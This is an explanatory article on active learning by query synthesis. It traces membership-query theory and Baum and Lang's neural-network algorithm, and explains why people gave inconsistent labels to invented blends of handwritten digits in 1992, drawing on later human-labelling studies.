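# When a learning program invents questions that people cannot answer

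## Learning a category by asking for labels

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples it learns from and asks for their labels. In most systems it chooses among real examples, such as photographs or messages. In *query synthesis*, the program constructs the examples itself. In theory this is the most powerful form of active learning, and for some categories it cuts the number of labels needed from thousands to a few dozen, provided that someone can label the examples. When Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried the method with people in 1992, using images of handwritten characters, many of the constructed images were blends or blurs that nobody could label reliably.

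### Labels and boundaries

In a spam filter, each *example* is an email message, which the program receives as a list of numbers called *features*, such as how many links the message contains, what share of its letters are capitals, and whether the word "prize" occurs. The *label* is either "spam" or "not spam". A *classifier* is a rule that takes the features of any message and returns a label, and *training* is the search for a rule that fits the labelled examples and will also work on new messages.

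If each feature is an axis, every message is a point in a space. The classifier divides that space into a spam region and a region for everything else, and the *decision boundary* is the surface where the label changes. The learner has only an estimate of the true boundary. A label for a point deep inside the spam region rarely changes that estimate, because nearly all the rules that fit the labels so far already give that point the same label. Those rules give different labels to points near the boundary, so a learner that can choose its questions improves its estimate most by asking there.

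Choosing which examples to label matters because labelling takes a lot of time. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking up speech word by word takes about ten times as long as the recording, and marking up its individual sounds takes about 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of talk. In a small demonstration in the survey, Settles scattered 400 points in two clouds and fitted a straight line between them from 30 labels. With 30 points picked at random, the line classified 70 per cent of the rest correctly. With 30 picked by *uncertainty sampling*, which selects the examples whose labels the current model predicts with the least confidence, it got 90 per cent. The best possible line would get about 98 per cent, so the random draw looks unlucky and the demonstration probably overstates the usual gain. The gap was smaller in a test on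 2,000 real newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, averaged over ten splits of the data. After 30 labels, uncertainty sampling got 81 per cent and random selection got 73.

### The oracle and the membership query

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the learner two routines to call. EXAMPLES returns a random positive example of the category, drawn according to how often each one occurs naturally. ORACLE takes an example the learner chooses and returns 1 if it belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. Valiant wrote that in a real system the oracle might be a human expert, a database of past observations, a deduction system or some mixture of these. In general, the *oracle* is whoever or whatever answers the learner's questions, including a laboratory experiment. Settles describes a robot that mixes a growth medium, adds a yeast mutant and uses whether the yeast thrives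 as the label.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) formally defined the question as a *membership query*, in which the learner shows the oracle one example and asks whether it belongs to the category. The answer is a single bit, yes or no. In Angluin's poker example, the category consists of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. If the first hand has a pair of twos and the second has a pair of jacks, the answer is no.

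A learner can discover a lot from such questions. Suppose that a message counts as spam when it has every feature on at least one of several hidden lists, and that extra features never turn spam into legitimate mail. The learner starts with a real spam message that mentions a prize, asks for bank details, is written in capitals and has an attachment. It removes the capitals and asks for a label again, putting them back only if the answer is "not spam". After testing each feature this way, it is left with one of the hidden lists, say the prize and the bank details. It then repeats the process with a spam message that lacks at least one feature on that list.

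Angluin, adapting an algorithm of Valiant's, proved that learning *m* hidden lists over *n* features takes at most *mn* membership queries. The method also needs up to *m* + 1 equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes its whole rule and receives either a yes or a counterexample. With five lists and 20 features, the learner makes at most 100 membership queries in a space of about a million combinations. The stripped-down messages in those queries may never have reached anyone's inbox.

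### A thousand labels or ten

Counting the questions a method needs requires a standard of success, and the usual one is *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"). The standard is set by two small numbers, ε and δ. A method meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it yields a rule with error at most ε on examples drawn from the real distribution, meaning the process that produces the actual data. The standard allows some chance of failure because any random sample can be unrepresentative.

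The standard example has one feature. Suppose a message is spam if its share of capital letters exceeds an unknown threshold θ, and suppose the shares in real mail are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A learner that receives random labelled messages can use the lowest share it has seen in a spam message as its guess for θ. That guess is off by more than ε only if no message in the sample has a share between θ and θ + ε. For *n* messages, the probability of this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), so (1/ε) ln(1/δ) labels are enough to keep it at or below δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,000 labels. Theorists usually leave out the factor ln(1/δ) and speak of "order 1/ε" labels, here 1,000.

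A learner that can choose its questions starts by asking about a message with exactly half its letters in capitals. If that message is spam, θ lies below 0.5, and if not, θ lies at 0.5 or above, so one answer removes half the range. If θ is 0.37, the first four questions fall at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and they leave only the interval from 0.3125 to 0.375. After *k* answers the interval is 2⁻ᵏ wide, so an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. Ten questions shrink the interval to 1/1,024, just under the 0.001 for which the random learner needed a thousand labels or more. For an error of one in a million, the random learner needs on the order of a million labels, compared with 20 for the learner that chooses.

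The random learner uses nearly all its labels on messages whose label it could have inferred. After a hundred labels, the interval of uncertainty is only about 0.02 wide, so about 49 of every 50 further messages fall outside it.

### Where the question comes from

Bisection needs a message to ask about at each midpoint, and the spam filter can get one from any of three sources.

| Source of the question | In the spam filter | What the learner decides |
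|---|---|---|
| Query synthesis | The program composes a new message | Every feature of the message |
| Stream-based sampling | Real messages arrive one at a time | Whether to ask about this message or let it pass |
| Pool-based sampling | An archive holds 50,000 real messages without labels | Which message in the archive to ask about next |

Settles found that pool-based sampling was by far the most common method in applied work, and that streams were better suited to devices with little memory or processing power. Both methods limit the learner to messages that exist, whereas query synthesis lets it ask about *off-distribution* inputs, which the process that produces the real data would almost never produce.

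The freedom to invent questions helps very little when the category is a threshold. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes how a learner can find the threshold from a pool of unlabeled messages instead. To reach an error rate of about ε, it draws about 1/ε messages and sorts them by their share of capitals. Their hidden labels must form a run of "not spam" followed by a run of "spam", so a binary search finds the switch with about log₂(1/ε) labels. If ε is 0.001, the learner needs about a thousand messages but only about ten labels.

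### Where invented points do better

The simplest classifier for more than one feature multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a cut-off. The boundary is a straight line with two features, a flat plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, with more. The set of points on one side is a *halfspace*. In *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a point *x* gets the label 1 if ⟨u, x⟩ > t, where *u* holds the weights and *t* is the cut-off.

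In Dasgupta's example of what can go wrong, the real data lie on a circle, and a straight line can separate any small arc from the rest. If the category is one such arc, holding a fraction ε of the data, then a question about a point elsewhere on the circle gets the answer "no" and rules out little more than the arc containing that point. The learner has to try the arcs one after another, which takes on the order of 1/ε labels, no better than labelling at random. This problem arises only when one label is rare. When both are common, a few random questions find an example of each, and binary search along the circle then finds the two places where the line crosses it.

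Query synthesis removes the bad case by letting the learner ask about points outside the data. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, show that halfspaces in two dimensions then need only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. The learner can query points on a second circle, a thousand times larger than the first and with the same centre. A line that barely clips the small circle cuts the large one almost exactly in half, so two opposite points on the large circle will nearly always have different labels. Bisection between them locates the two points where the line crosses the large circle, and these determine the line. For *n* points described by *d* features, Black and colleagues cite a method that recovers every label with on the order of *d* log²*d* log *n* synthesized queries, whereas a learner restricted to the points themselves may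 have to ask about all *n*.

Some categories are still hard to learn. Wang and Dughmi's counterexample is an interval on a line, where the answer is "yes" between two unknown values and "no" everywhere else. If the interval is tiny, a "no" doesn't show which direction it lies in, so freedom to ask anywhere does not help. They also point out that a learner with synthesized queries still needs some access to real data, because all the real examples might lie in a region it never asked about.

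A large enough pool can sometimes replace invented points. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, shows this for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. If, for every direction from the origin, real examples occur in that direction or its opposite, and they never concentrate on a hyperplane through the origin, a learner with a large enough pool needs nearly as few labels as one that uses query synthesis. This requires more unlabelled data. In three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions raises the number of labels back to the order of 1/ε, because the pool may lack rare points that query synthesis could construct.

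### An answer for every point

In all of these counts, the oracle is a mathematical function that takes coordinates from the learner and returns the label that the true rule assigns to them. This works for a halfspace because the weighted sum has a value at every point. But a person deciding whether a message is spam has to read the message and has no such formula to apply. If the two features are the number of links and exclamation marks, some points on the large circle describe a message with thousands of links, and others describe a message with a negative number of links.

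Angluin thought it reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases generated by a learning system. *Queries and Concept Learning* places the difficulty with the program, which might struggle, for example, to produce a complete simulated X-ray of a possible tumour showing the features it had identified as relevant. Angluin also expected real answers to contain errors, either from consistent ignorance or bias in the informant or from a random process. Both kinds of error are possible only if the question has a right answer.

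Valiant's paper supports invented questions less than its ORACLE routine suggests. In the most general form of the theory, the teacher's and learner's rules have to agree only on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, and how they treat unnatural inputs is irrelevant. Valiant concluded that when concepts spread through a population, "what consensus there is will only be meaningful for natural inputs." A learner that synthesizes its queries may get its most useful labels from unnatural inputs. The speed it gains from them depends on the assumption that the oracle has a correct answer for every input the learner can construct.

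## The 1992 test with handwritten characters

Lang and Baum tested an algorithm that Baum had designed for training neural networks with membership queries. It had already done very well with a computer program as its oracle. The algorithm creates nearly all its questions with one procedure, which starts by mixing two real examples. This procedure largely determines what people see when they replace the program as the oracle.

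### Networks made of halfspaces

The networks have two layers. Each unit in the first layer, called a *hidden unit*, represents a halfspace. Its weights and its *threshold*, or cut-off, define a hyperplane, and the unit outputs 1 for points on one side and 0 for the rest. The output unit does the same with the hidden units' outputs, so a point's label depends only on which side of each hyperplane it lies. If the inputs are the brightness values of an image's pixels, an image of 16 by 16 pixels is a point in a space of 256 dimensions.

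Fitting a single halfspace to labelled examples is easy when one exists that fits, but fitting two is much harder. Suppose the positive examples are the points inside both halfspaces. Every negative example then lies outside at least one of them, but its label doesn't show which. If the learner knew, it could fit each halfspace separately. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways (about 10³⁰) to divide 100 negative examples between the two, which is far too many to try.

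This is a version of the *credit assignment problem*, which is working out which hidden unit should account for which example. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, started from a 1988 result on this problem. Blum and Rivest had proved that finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-hard even for networks with only two hidden units. A method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

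The usual way to train a network was, and still is, backpropagation. It starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them in small steps that reduce the error. It often works, but it can settle in a *local minimum*, where no small change reduces the error even though a much better set of weights exists.

### Finding one hidden unit

Baum's algorithm avoids the problem by locating the hidden units one at a time. It is easiest to explain when the oracle is a network of this kind that the learner is trying to copy.

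The learner takes one positive and one negative example from its training set. Since the target network gives them different labels, at least one of its hidden units must respond differently to them, so that unit's hyperplane crosses the line segment between the two points. The learner asks for the label of the midpoint. A hyperplane must cross the half of the segment between the midpoint and the example with the opposite label, so the learner then asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on. This is the same bisection that finds a spam threshold, applied along a line in a space with many dimensions. After *b* questions, the learner has located a point on the hyperplane to *b* binary digits.

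With two inputs, a hidden unit's boundary might be the line x + 2y = 4, with points below it positive. The learner starts with a positive example at (0, 0) and a negative one at (10, 0). It queries the points on the horizontal axis at 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, and the answers are negative, positive, positive and negative. The boundary therefore crosses the axis between 3.75 and 4.375, and further queries can bring the estimate as close to 4 as needed.

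The learner needs *n* points to determine a hyperplane in *n* dimensions, so after finding the first it has to find *n* − 1 more. For each one, it adds a small vector to the first point, which generally moves it off the hyperplane, and then searches for a point back on the hyperplane. Baum and Lang describe this search as slightly more complicated than bisection. The full algorithm also checks that all the points lie on the same hyperplane, since some could have come from a neighbouring one.

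In the two-input case, the learner might move from (4, 0) to (4, 1), learn that the new point is negative, and search left until it reaches the boundary at (2, 1). Substituting the two boundary points into w₁x + w₂y = 1 gives 4w₁ = 1 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. So w₁ is ¼ and w₂ is ½, which is the line x + 2y = 4 again. With *n* inputs, the learner solves *n* equations in *n* unknowns in the same way.

It then repeats the procedure with other pairs of examples to collect more hyperplanes. Once it has enough, it runs every training example through the hidden units, which turn each example into a string of 0s and 1s. Linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, can then find a single halfspace that separates the positive strings from the negative ones. This halfspace gives the output weights.

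If each of the *n* points takes roughly *b* queries, a network with 200 inputs and a precision of 20 binary digits needs about 4,000 queries for one hidden unit. Nearly all of these queries are about points very close to the boundary, because the learner stays near its first boundary point until it starts on a new pair.

### Four hidden units and beyond

Baum (1990), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm That Learns Two Hidden Unit Nets*, proved that the method, which uses examples and membership queries, meets the PAC standard for networks with two hidden units. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and with the accuracy and confidence required. Without queries, Baum could prove a similar result only for distributions in which every input *x* is as likely as its opposite, −*x*. Images don't meet that condition if brightness runs from zero upwards, because an image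 then has no opposite.

A second paper, Baum's *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Learning Neural Nets* (1990), described a more powerful query algorithm for networks with four hidden units and for categories formed by the intersection of *k* halfspaces. The result for four units is consistent with Blum and Rivest's theorem, which covers only learning from examples. The query learner can also use queries to test directly where a hyperplane lies.

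Larger networks have no such guarantee. Several hyperplanes may cross the segment between two examples, and bisection finds only one of them. Baum and Lang point out that an adversary could design a network and a distribution of examples for which the learner keeps finding the same hyperplanes. Even after searching between every pair of examples in its training set, the learner would still miss some of the hyperplanes needed to compute the function.

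They expected this to matter less in ordinary cases. If a hyperplane is hard to find because few training examples lie near it, then few test examples from the same distribution will lie near it either, and a network without it will make few extra mistakes.

### Tests with a program as the oracle

Baum and Lang first tested the method on randomly generated target networks. They passed each hidden hyperplane through random points on a sphere, chose random output weights, and drew the training examples from strings of 0s and 1s. Backpropagation took less than a day to reach 97 per cent accuracy on a target with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units. On two larger targets (100 inputs with 50 hidden units, and 200 inputs with 30), it ran for 150 hours and ended in local minima that fitted only 90 per cent of the training data. Query learning reached 99 per cent on either target in an hour and a half.

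Baum and Lang then enlarged the network to 200 inputs and 200 hidden units. In each of five trials, they searched between 10,000 pairs of examples and found at least 197 of the 200 hyperplanes. With a few missing, no set of output weights could fit all the examples, so they used approximate weights. The networks still classified at least 98 per cent of new examples correctly.

The next target was parity, a function that returns 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if the number is even. The midpoint between two strings of bits usually contains halves, and parity is not defined for an input such as (1, 0.5, 0). Baum and Lang had to extend the function to such inputs before they could ask any questions.

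The extension comes from a known network that computes parity. Its hidden units all give every input a weight of 1, their thresholds are ½, 1½, 2½ and so on, and the output weights alternate between 1 and −1. The hyperplanes are parallel and cut the space into diagonal slabs, each containing all the strings with a particular number of 1s. Any other point gets the parity of the strings in its slab. For example, the entries of (1, 0.5, 0.2) add up to 1.7, which puts the point in the slab of strings with two 1s, so its parity is even.

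With 200 bits, the learner took 30 minutes of computing time to search between 30,000 random pairs, and it found only 46 of the 200 hyperplanes. The finished network was still right 99.7 per cent of the time. The 46 hyperplanes were the ones nearest the middle, which are enough to tell apart strings with between 77 and 123 ones. About 99.9 per cent of random 200-bit strings fall in that range, so the network would almost never need the rest.

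This result depends on the extension as well as on the algorithm. Many functions agree with parity on strings of bits and differ elsewhere, and Baum and Lang could choose one made of flat boundaries, which the algorithm is designed to find. The choice was legitimate, since only the labels of the bit strings mattered. But it meant that they had supplied a definite answer to every question the learner could construct.

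Baum and Lang did the same for the two-spirals problem, a well-known test at the time. The task is to separate two sets of points that wind around each other in a plane. They had 194 training points, and they defined an oracle function that covered the plane to answer queries about the space between those points.

The boundary between the spirals is curved, so the learner has no fixed set of hidden units to discover. Each line it finds is a tangent to the curve, and since a curve has infinitely many tangents, the learner can keep adding units that contribute little. Baum and Lang tried two remedies. The first rejected any new unit whose weights were too similar to an existing unit's. The second searched in two stages, at first only between training examples that no existing line separated, and then between misclassified examples and nearby examples of the other class. They ran ten trials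 of each version and ten of backpropagation, and tested the networks on 576 further points along the spirals.

| Method | Hidden units | Errors on 194 training points | Errors on 576 test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, all units kept | 90 to 160 | 0 | 70 to 136 |
| Queries, similar units rejected | 65 to 80 | 0 | 47 to 72 |
| Queries, two-stage search | 49 to 59 | 0 | 15 to 45 |
| Backpropagation | 60 | 9 on average | 80 to 125 |

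The two-stage networks made 29 test errors on average, or about 5 per cent. None of the ten backpropagation runs fitted all the training points, although 60 hidden units were more than enough. A backpropagation network with 50 hidden units came much closer when Baum and Lang started it from weights they had designed by hand, which suggests that the problem was the search for weights and not the size of the network.

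The comparison is somewhat uneven, because backpropagation had only the 194 labels, while the query learner could get the label of any point in the plane. Still, the results on the larger random networks were striking, and Baum and Lang concluded that methods like theirs were "essential to the future of connectionism", meaning research on neural networks. Backpropagation outlasted these methods and came to be used on much larger networks and data sets than anyone could use in 1990.

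### A person as the oracle

In all three tests the oracle was a function that a computer could evaluate at any point. A learner with such a function already has the answer in some form, so the method would be useful only if a person or some other source could answer the queries. According to the abstract of *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (Baum, 1991), it seemed that a learner could get its queries answered for most problems of interest, for example "by appeal to a human expert."

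Handwriting looks like a good case for relying on human judgment, because most people can read a digit at a glance but nobody can write down the rule they use. Lang and Baum tried it and published the outcome in 1992 as *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used*, at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in Beijing. This account of the experiment relies on four later papers, which describe it briefly and in slightly different ways.

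The 1990 algorithm gives a good idea of the questions. If the learner works directly on pixels, the midpoint between two images is their pixel-by-pixel average. For a 5 and a 7, the first query would show both digits superimposed at half strength, with full black only where their strokes overlap. The next would contain three parts of one digit to one part of the other. Later queries would close in on the mixture at which the label changes. To find the remaining *n* − 1 points, the learner would then make small changes to that mixture and ask about each result.

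*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an attempt to have a program learn to recognise handwritten digits. A typical query was a random-looking blur halfway between, say, a 5 and a 7. The people who had to label the blurs "gave very inconsistent responses," and according to the paper this derailed the attempt.

Settles describes the test as using handwritten characters and focuses on the images. Many contained no recognisable symbol, only artificial hybrids without any natural meaning. Settles calls this an unexpected problem but does not mention how people responded to the images or how well the network performed. Settles also gives the authors' names in the opposite order.

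*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2018) mentions both characters and digits, and says that the query images often had no structure and looked meaningless to people. The paper is not quite consistent about the consequences, since its abstract says Lang and Baum observed noisier labels from people, while its introduction says only that a learner may receive noisy labels for such images.

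Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, reproduce some of the original query images beside images from their own method, which uses a generative model. They report that the 1992 results were poor because people sometimes could not recognise the images. Zhu and Bento also separated 5s from 7s in one of their own tests, and described the task as reminiscent of the earlier work. Lang and Baum may not have used only those two digits, though, because the word "say" in the 1997 account suggests that the pair was just an example.

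These descriptions of the images are easy to reconcile, since averaging two digits with similar outlines could produce a plausible hybrid, while averaging two that hardly overlap would leave a grey tangle. The accounts differ more on how often the images were unreadable. Angluin and colleagues describe this as typical, Settles says it was true of many images, and Zhu and Bento say it happened only sometimes. The claim that people answered inconsistently rests mainly on the 1997 paper, which is the closest in time to the experiment and the only one of the four accounts to describe the answers. None of the four gives the number of participants, the number of images they labelled or an error rate.

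Both the oracle and the learning problem changed between the 1990 tests and the 1992 experiment. The random networks and the parity function had flat boundaries that the algorithm could in principle recover exactly. The two spirals did not, but they had only two inputs. Handwritten characters have many more inputs, and there is no reason to expect a small set of hyperplanes to separate them, so the algorithm might have struggled even with perfect answers. A control run in which a program answered the same queries would have distinguished this explanation from people's difficulty in answering, but none of the later papers mentions one. Such a run would have been hard to arrange because the program would have needed to classify every blend of two characters.

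The answers were probably still a large part of the problem. The algorithm is designed to move towards the images that are hardest to classify and stay there, and it has no step to handle an answer that conflicts with earlier ones. Angluin and colleagues had no doubt that the difficulty of the questions caused the failure.

Awasthi and colleagues connect the experiment with the little enthusiasm that people who build learning systems have shown for membership queries. Another obstacle they mention is that the people who supply the labels have to be available while the algorithm runs. In Baum's method each midpoint depends on the previous answer, so nobody can prepare the images in advance, and at thousands of questions per hidden unit the sessions would be very long. But Awasthi and colleagues think the strangeness of the queries probably matters more.

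It is unclear from the published descriptions what "inconsistent" meant. Different people may have labeled the same blur differently, or one person may have called it a 5 once and a 7 the next time. Each person may also have answered consistently, but in a pattern that no sensible boundary between the digits could fit.

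## Why people cannot answer, and what a bad answer does to the learner

People can fail to label an invented example for different reasons, and their answers go wrong in different ways. Someone who recognizes nothing in an image may guess at random, and someone who sees two things in it may keep changing their mind. Someone who understands the question but has no basis for answering it may still give the same answer every time.

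### What can be wrong with a question

Some invented images have no recognisable content. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, produced many of these while comparing digit classifiers with human vision. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one classifier labelled the image a 7 and another labelled it a 3. When both were ordinary classifiers, trained only to map images to labels, the images were mostly meaningless to people, although both classifiers were confident. One of these classifiers was trained with letters, scrambled digits and scraps of photographs as examples of non-digits, yet it still detected digits in images that nobody could read.

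A blend of two categories has the opposite problem, because it contains evidence for both. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *bistable* images, such as the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit, from *indeterminate* ones, which don't contain enough evidence for any coherent reading. A person looking at a bistable blend of a 5 and a 7 may see a good 5 and a moment later a good 7, so they can honestly give two different answers.

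Other questions are easy to read but describe something that cannot exist. *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning* (Lewis and Catlett, 1994) gives the classic example: "is a pregnant non-smoking male at high risk for heart disease?" A learner that sets each feature independently can easily produce this patient. A doctor might answer by consistently ignoring either the pregnancy or the sex, but the answer would still affect predictions for real patients. In a classifier that gives each feature a weight, answering "high risk" raises the weights for "pregnant" and "male", which also apply to pregnant women and to men.

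### Between two real images

Baum's algorithm starts from the midpoint between two real examples, and for images this midpoint is usually unlike the real data. Suppose a 5 and a 7 each cover 50 of an image's 256 pixels with ink and overlap on 20. Their average has 20 black pixels and 60 half-grey ones. Scanned handwriting is mostly black or white, with grey only at the edges of strokes, so a pen would almost never produce this image. Even two 5s give a double image if one sits slightly to the left of the other.

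The real data in Dasgupta's example lay on a circle, so the midpoint between two data points lies inside the circle, away from the data. Real images similarly occupy a thin, curved part of the space of possible pixel values, and a straight line between two of them generally leaves that part. Midpoints are harmless when a feature can take any value in between. For example, the midpoint between a message with 20 per cent capitals and one with 40 per cent is an ordinary message with 30 per cent.

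The blended digit may also have no correct label. A shape is a 5 because people write it to mean five and other people read it that way. Nobody wrote the blend, and no convention covers it. Baum and Lang had the same problem with parity and solved it by choosing an extension, but nobody has chosen one for handwritten digits. A researcher could define a blend's label as whatever most people answer, which would give the learner something to discover. But that label would reflect how people guess when they have to, which might change with the instructions or the viewing time, and it would have little to do with which digits people actually write.

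### Ten questions with one informative answer

A correct label reduces the learner's uncertainty about where the boundary between two categories lies. The person's uncertainty is different, because they can already see the whole image and there may be nothing more to find out. Insisting on an answer produces a label but doesn't make the category any more definite. The two kinds of uncertainty tend to occur on the same images, because as the learner closes in on the boundary, the images in its questions increasingly resemble both categories.

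Suppose that on the line from a 5 at *t* = 0 to a 7 at *t* = 1, people reliably answer "5" below 0.35 and "7" above 0.65, and answer as if tossing a coin in between. Ten steps of bisection might then go like this.

| Question | Position *t* | Answer | What decided it | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | Coin | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | Image | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 5 | Coin | 0.375 to 0.5 |
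| 4 | 0.4375 | 7 | Coin | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.4063 | 5 | Coin | 0.4063 to 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.4219 | 5 | Coin | 0.4219 to 0.4375 |
| 7 | 0.4297 | 7 | Coin | 0.4219 to 0.4297 |
| 8 | 0.4258 | 7 | Coin | 0.4219 to 0.4258 |
| 9 | 0.4238 | 5 | Coin | 0.4238 to 0.4258 |
| 10 | 0.4248 | 5 | Coin | 0.4248 to 0.4258 |

Only the second answer depended on the image. After the third, the whole interval lies inside the arbitrary band, so later answers give no information about the category. The learner still ends with an interval about 0.001 wide, while the people's reliable answers only place the change within a band 300 times as wide. With different coin tosses, the same procedure could have ended between 0.583 and 0.584.

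This run is fairly typical. If the tosses are fair, half of all runs get one reliable answer out of ten, three-eighths get three, and one-eighth get five, for an average of 2.25. Runs get more reliable answers when the search happens to drift to the edge of the band.

The learner cannot detect a bad answer, because each question falls inside the current interval and its answer cannot contradict an earlier one. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers leads to a different interval of the same width.

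An error in the boundary's position might not matter much, because few real digits fall inside the band. But with more than one dimension the learner also has to find the boundary's direction, and errors there affect real digits. Suppose the best boundary is the vertical line *x* = 0.5, with 5s to its left and 7s to its right. The learner looks for two points on it, one at *y* = 0 and the other at *y* = 0.1. Arbitrary answers could put the first at *x* = 0.35 and the second at *x* = 0.65, each 0.15 from the boundary but on opposite sides. The line through them shifts 0.3 in *x* for every 0.1 in *y*, so it is tilted arctan(3), or about 72 degrees, from the vertical. The learner would then classify a clear 5 at (0, −0.2) as a 7.

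That is the worst case for points this close together, but if each point is equally likely to land anywhere in the band, half of all pairs still tilt the line by more than 41 degrees. The learner could reduce the tilt by spacing its points further apart. At a distance of 1, the same worst-case errors tilt the line by only 17 degrees. Baum's algorithm instead takes small steps from its first boundary point.

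### How far people agree

The band of 0.35 to 0.65 was an assumption, but Hu and colleagues measured something similar. They used an image generator to make 300 images that mixed the concepts "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions from 30 to 70 per cent. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose one of the two animals. On average they switched from "duck" to "rabbit" when the mixture was 47 to 49 per cent rabbit, depending on a generator setting. Judging by the slopes of the fitted curves, the share of "rabbit" answers rose from 10 to 90 per cent over roughly 0.16 to 0.28 of the scale, which is narrower than the 0.3-wide band in the example.

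Eight image classifiers switched from "duck" to "rabbit" earlier, between 36 and 46 per cent rabbit, where people still leaned towards "duck". A learner with such a boundary would get some useful answers by asking about images there. The answers would become less useful as the learner improved, because its boundary would move towards the point where people are evenly split.

People who must choose between two animals cannot report that they saw neither. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested pixel averages of small photographs, which are closer to what Baum's algorithm would construct. They told 81 people which two categories each of 2,070 blends contained, and asked for the proportions and how confident they were. Average confidence was 0.79 when one photograph made up 90 per cent of the blend, and 0.63 when the two had equal shares. The median estimate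 for equal blends was close to half, but estimates varied a lot between images. An equal blend of pixels doesn't always look equal to people, who judged one such blend of a bird and a cat to be 99 per cent bird.

In a small follow-up, Collins and colleagues showed 100 blends to eight people without naming the categories. The participants assigned 38.3 per cent of the probability to categories that were not in the blend. If the same holds for digits, a person who has to choose between 5 and 7 may see something more like a 3.

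Golan and colleagues showed thirty people 720 of the synthetic digit images and 100 real digits. Participants rated the probability of each digit separately, so they could reject all ten by giving each a zero. In pilot runs for a second experiment, which used small colour images, a minority of people gave zeros to every image that wasn't a natural photograph. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to rate any hint at 25 per cent or more, and offered a bonus for detecting difficult objects. This suited their aim of comparing models with human perception, but it also shows how easily a labelling task can turn "there is nothing there" into a positive answer.

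The largest of these experiments used digits. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered an image generator towards digits that one classifier rated equally likely to be either of two numbers, or that two classifiers labelled differently. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. For close to 80 per cent of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

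People often agreed on which of the two intended digits an image showed. Wei and colleagues counted a split as successful if each intended digit also received at least 10 per cent of the answers. The easiest pairs to confuse were 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but even for these only a little over a third of the images qualified. For 7 and 8, under 3 per cent did. These figures probably overstate real ambiguity, because each image had about six answers and one mistaken answer was enough to count as a split.

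Wei and colleagues, however, had already removed the least readable images. In a separate experiment, they asked people whether each image was a digit, trained a model on the answers, and used it to screen the final set. Lang and Baum's study had no such screening. When Wei and colleagues made images by earlier methods, without a generator trained on real digits to keep the images realistic, participants could not recognise them and answered almost at random.

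A classifier's uncertainty may be a poor guide to which questions people will find hard. For one of Wei and colleagues' classifiers, the rank correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement was only 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers had chosen the images by how classifiers responded to them, which could by itself have weakened the correlation. After the classifier was trained on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports two tests of a model's uncertainty, one on merged pairs of digits and one on unfamiliar images, such as chest scans and digits with shuffled pixels. Switching off random parts of a network, a common technique for estimating uncertainty, failed to correct the model's estimates in either test.

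These experiments also help clarify what "inconsistent" meant in 1992. When Collins and colleagues repeated two images at the end of a session, people's estimates of the mixture changed by a median of only 0.03. Wei and colleagues adapted a model to each of 246 participants, and for 241 of them it predicted the person's answers better than a model of the whole group did. At least some of the disagreement therefore comes from stable differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) proposes the same explanation for facial expressions, in a study where 66 people made 22,450 judgments of 1,678 faces. But these results don't rule out that one person might sometimes see a 5 and sometimes a 7 in the same image.

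Collins and colleagues also measured how such answers affect a learner. They trained classifiers on 7,000 real photographs and the 2,070 blends, and scored them by how far their predictions were from people's labels for other real photographs, so lower scores are better. Without the blends, the score was 2.02. Adding blends labelled with their true proportions lowered it to 1.65, but labelling them with people's average estimates lowered it only to 1.78. Using people's estimates but spreading each label over more categories when people were less confident lowered the score to 1.48. Some of that gain may come from the spreading itself, because the main comparison did not include true proportions spread in the same way.

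### Yeast as the oracle

Query synthesis can work well when an experiment supplies the labels. Settles contrasts the 1992 failure with the yeast robot that King, Whelan and colleagues built and described in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). The robot had to work out which yeast genes are responsible for which steps in making a group of amino acids. Each question combined a strain that lacked one gene with a growth medium containing chosen chemicals. The yeast would either grow or not, which supplied a label even if nobody had tried that combination before.

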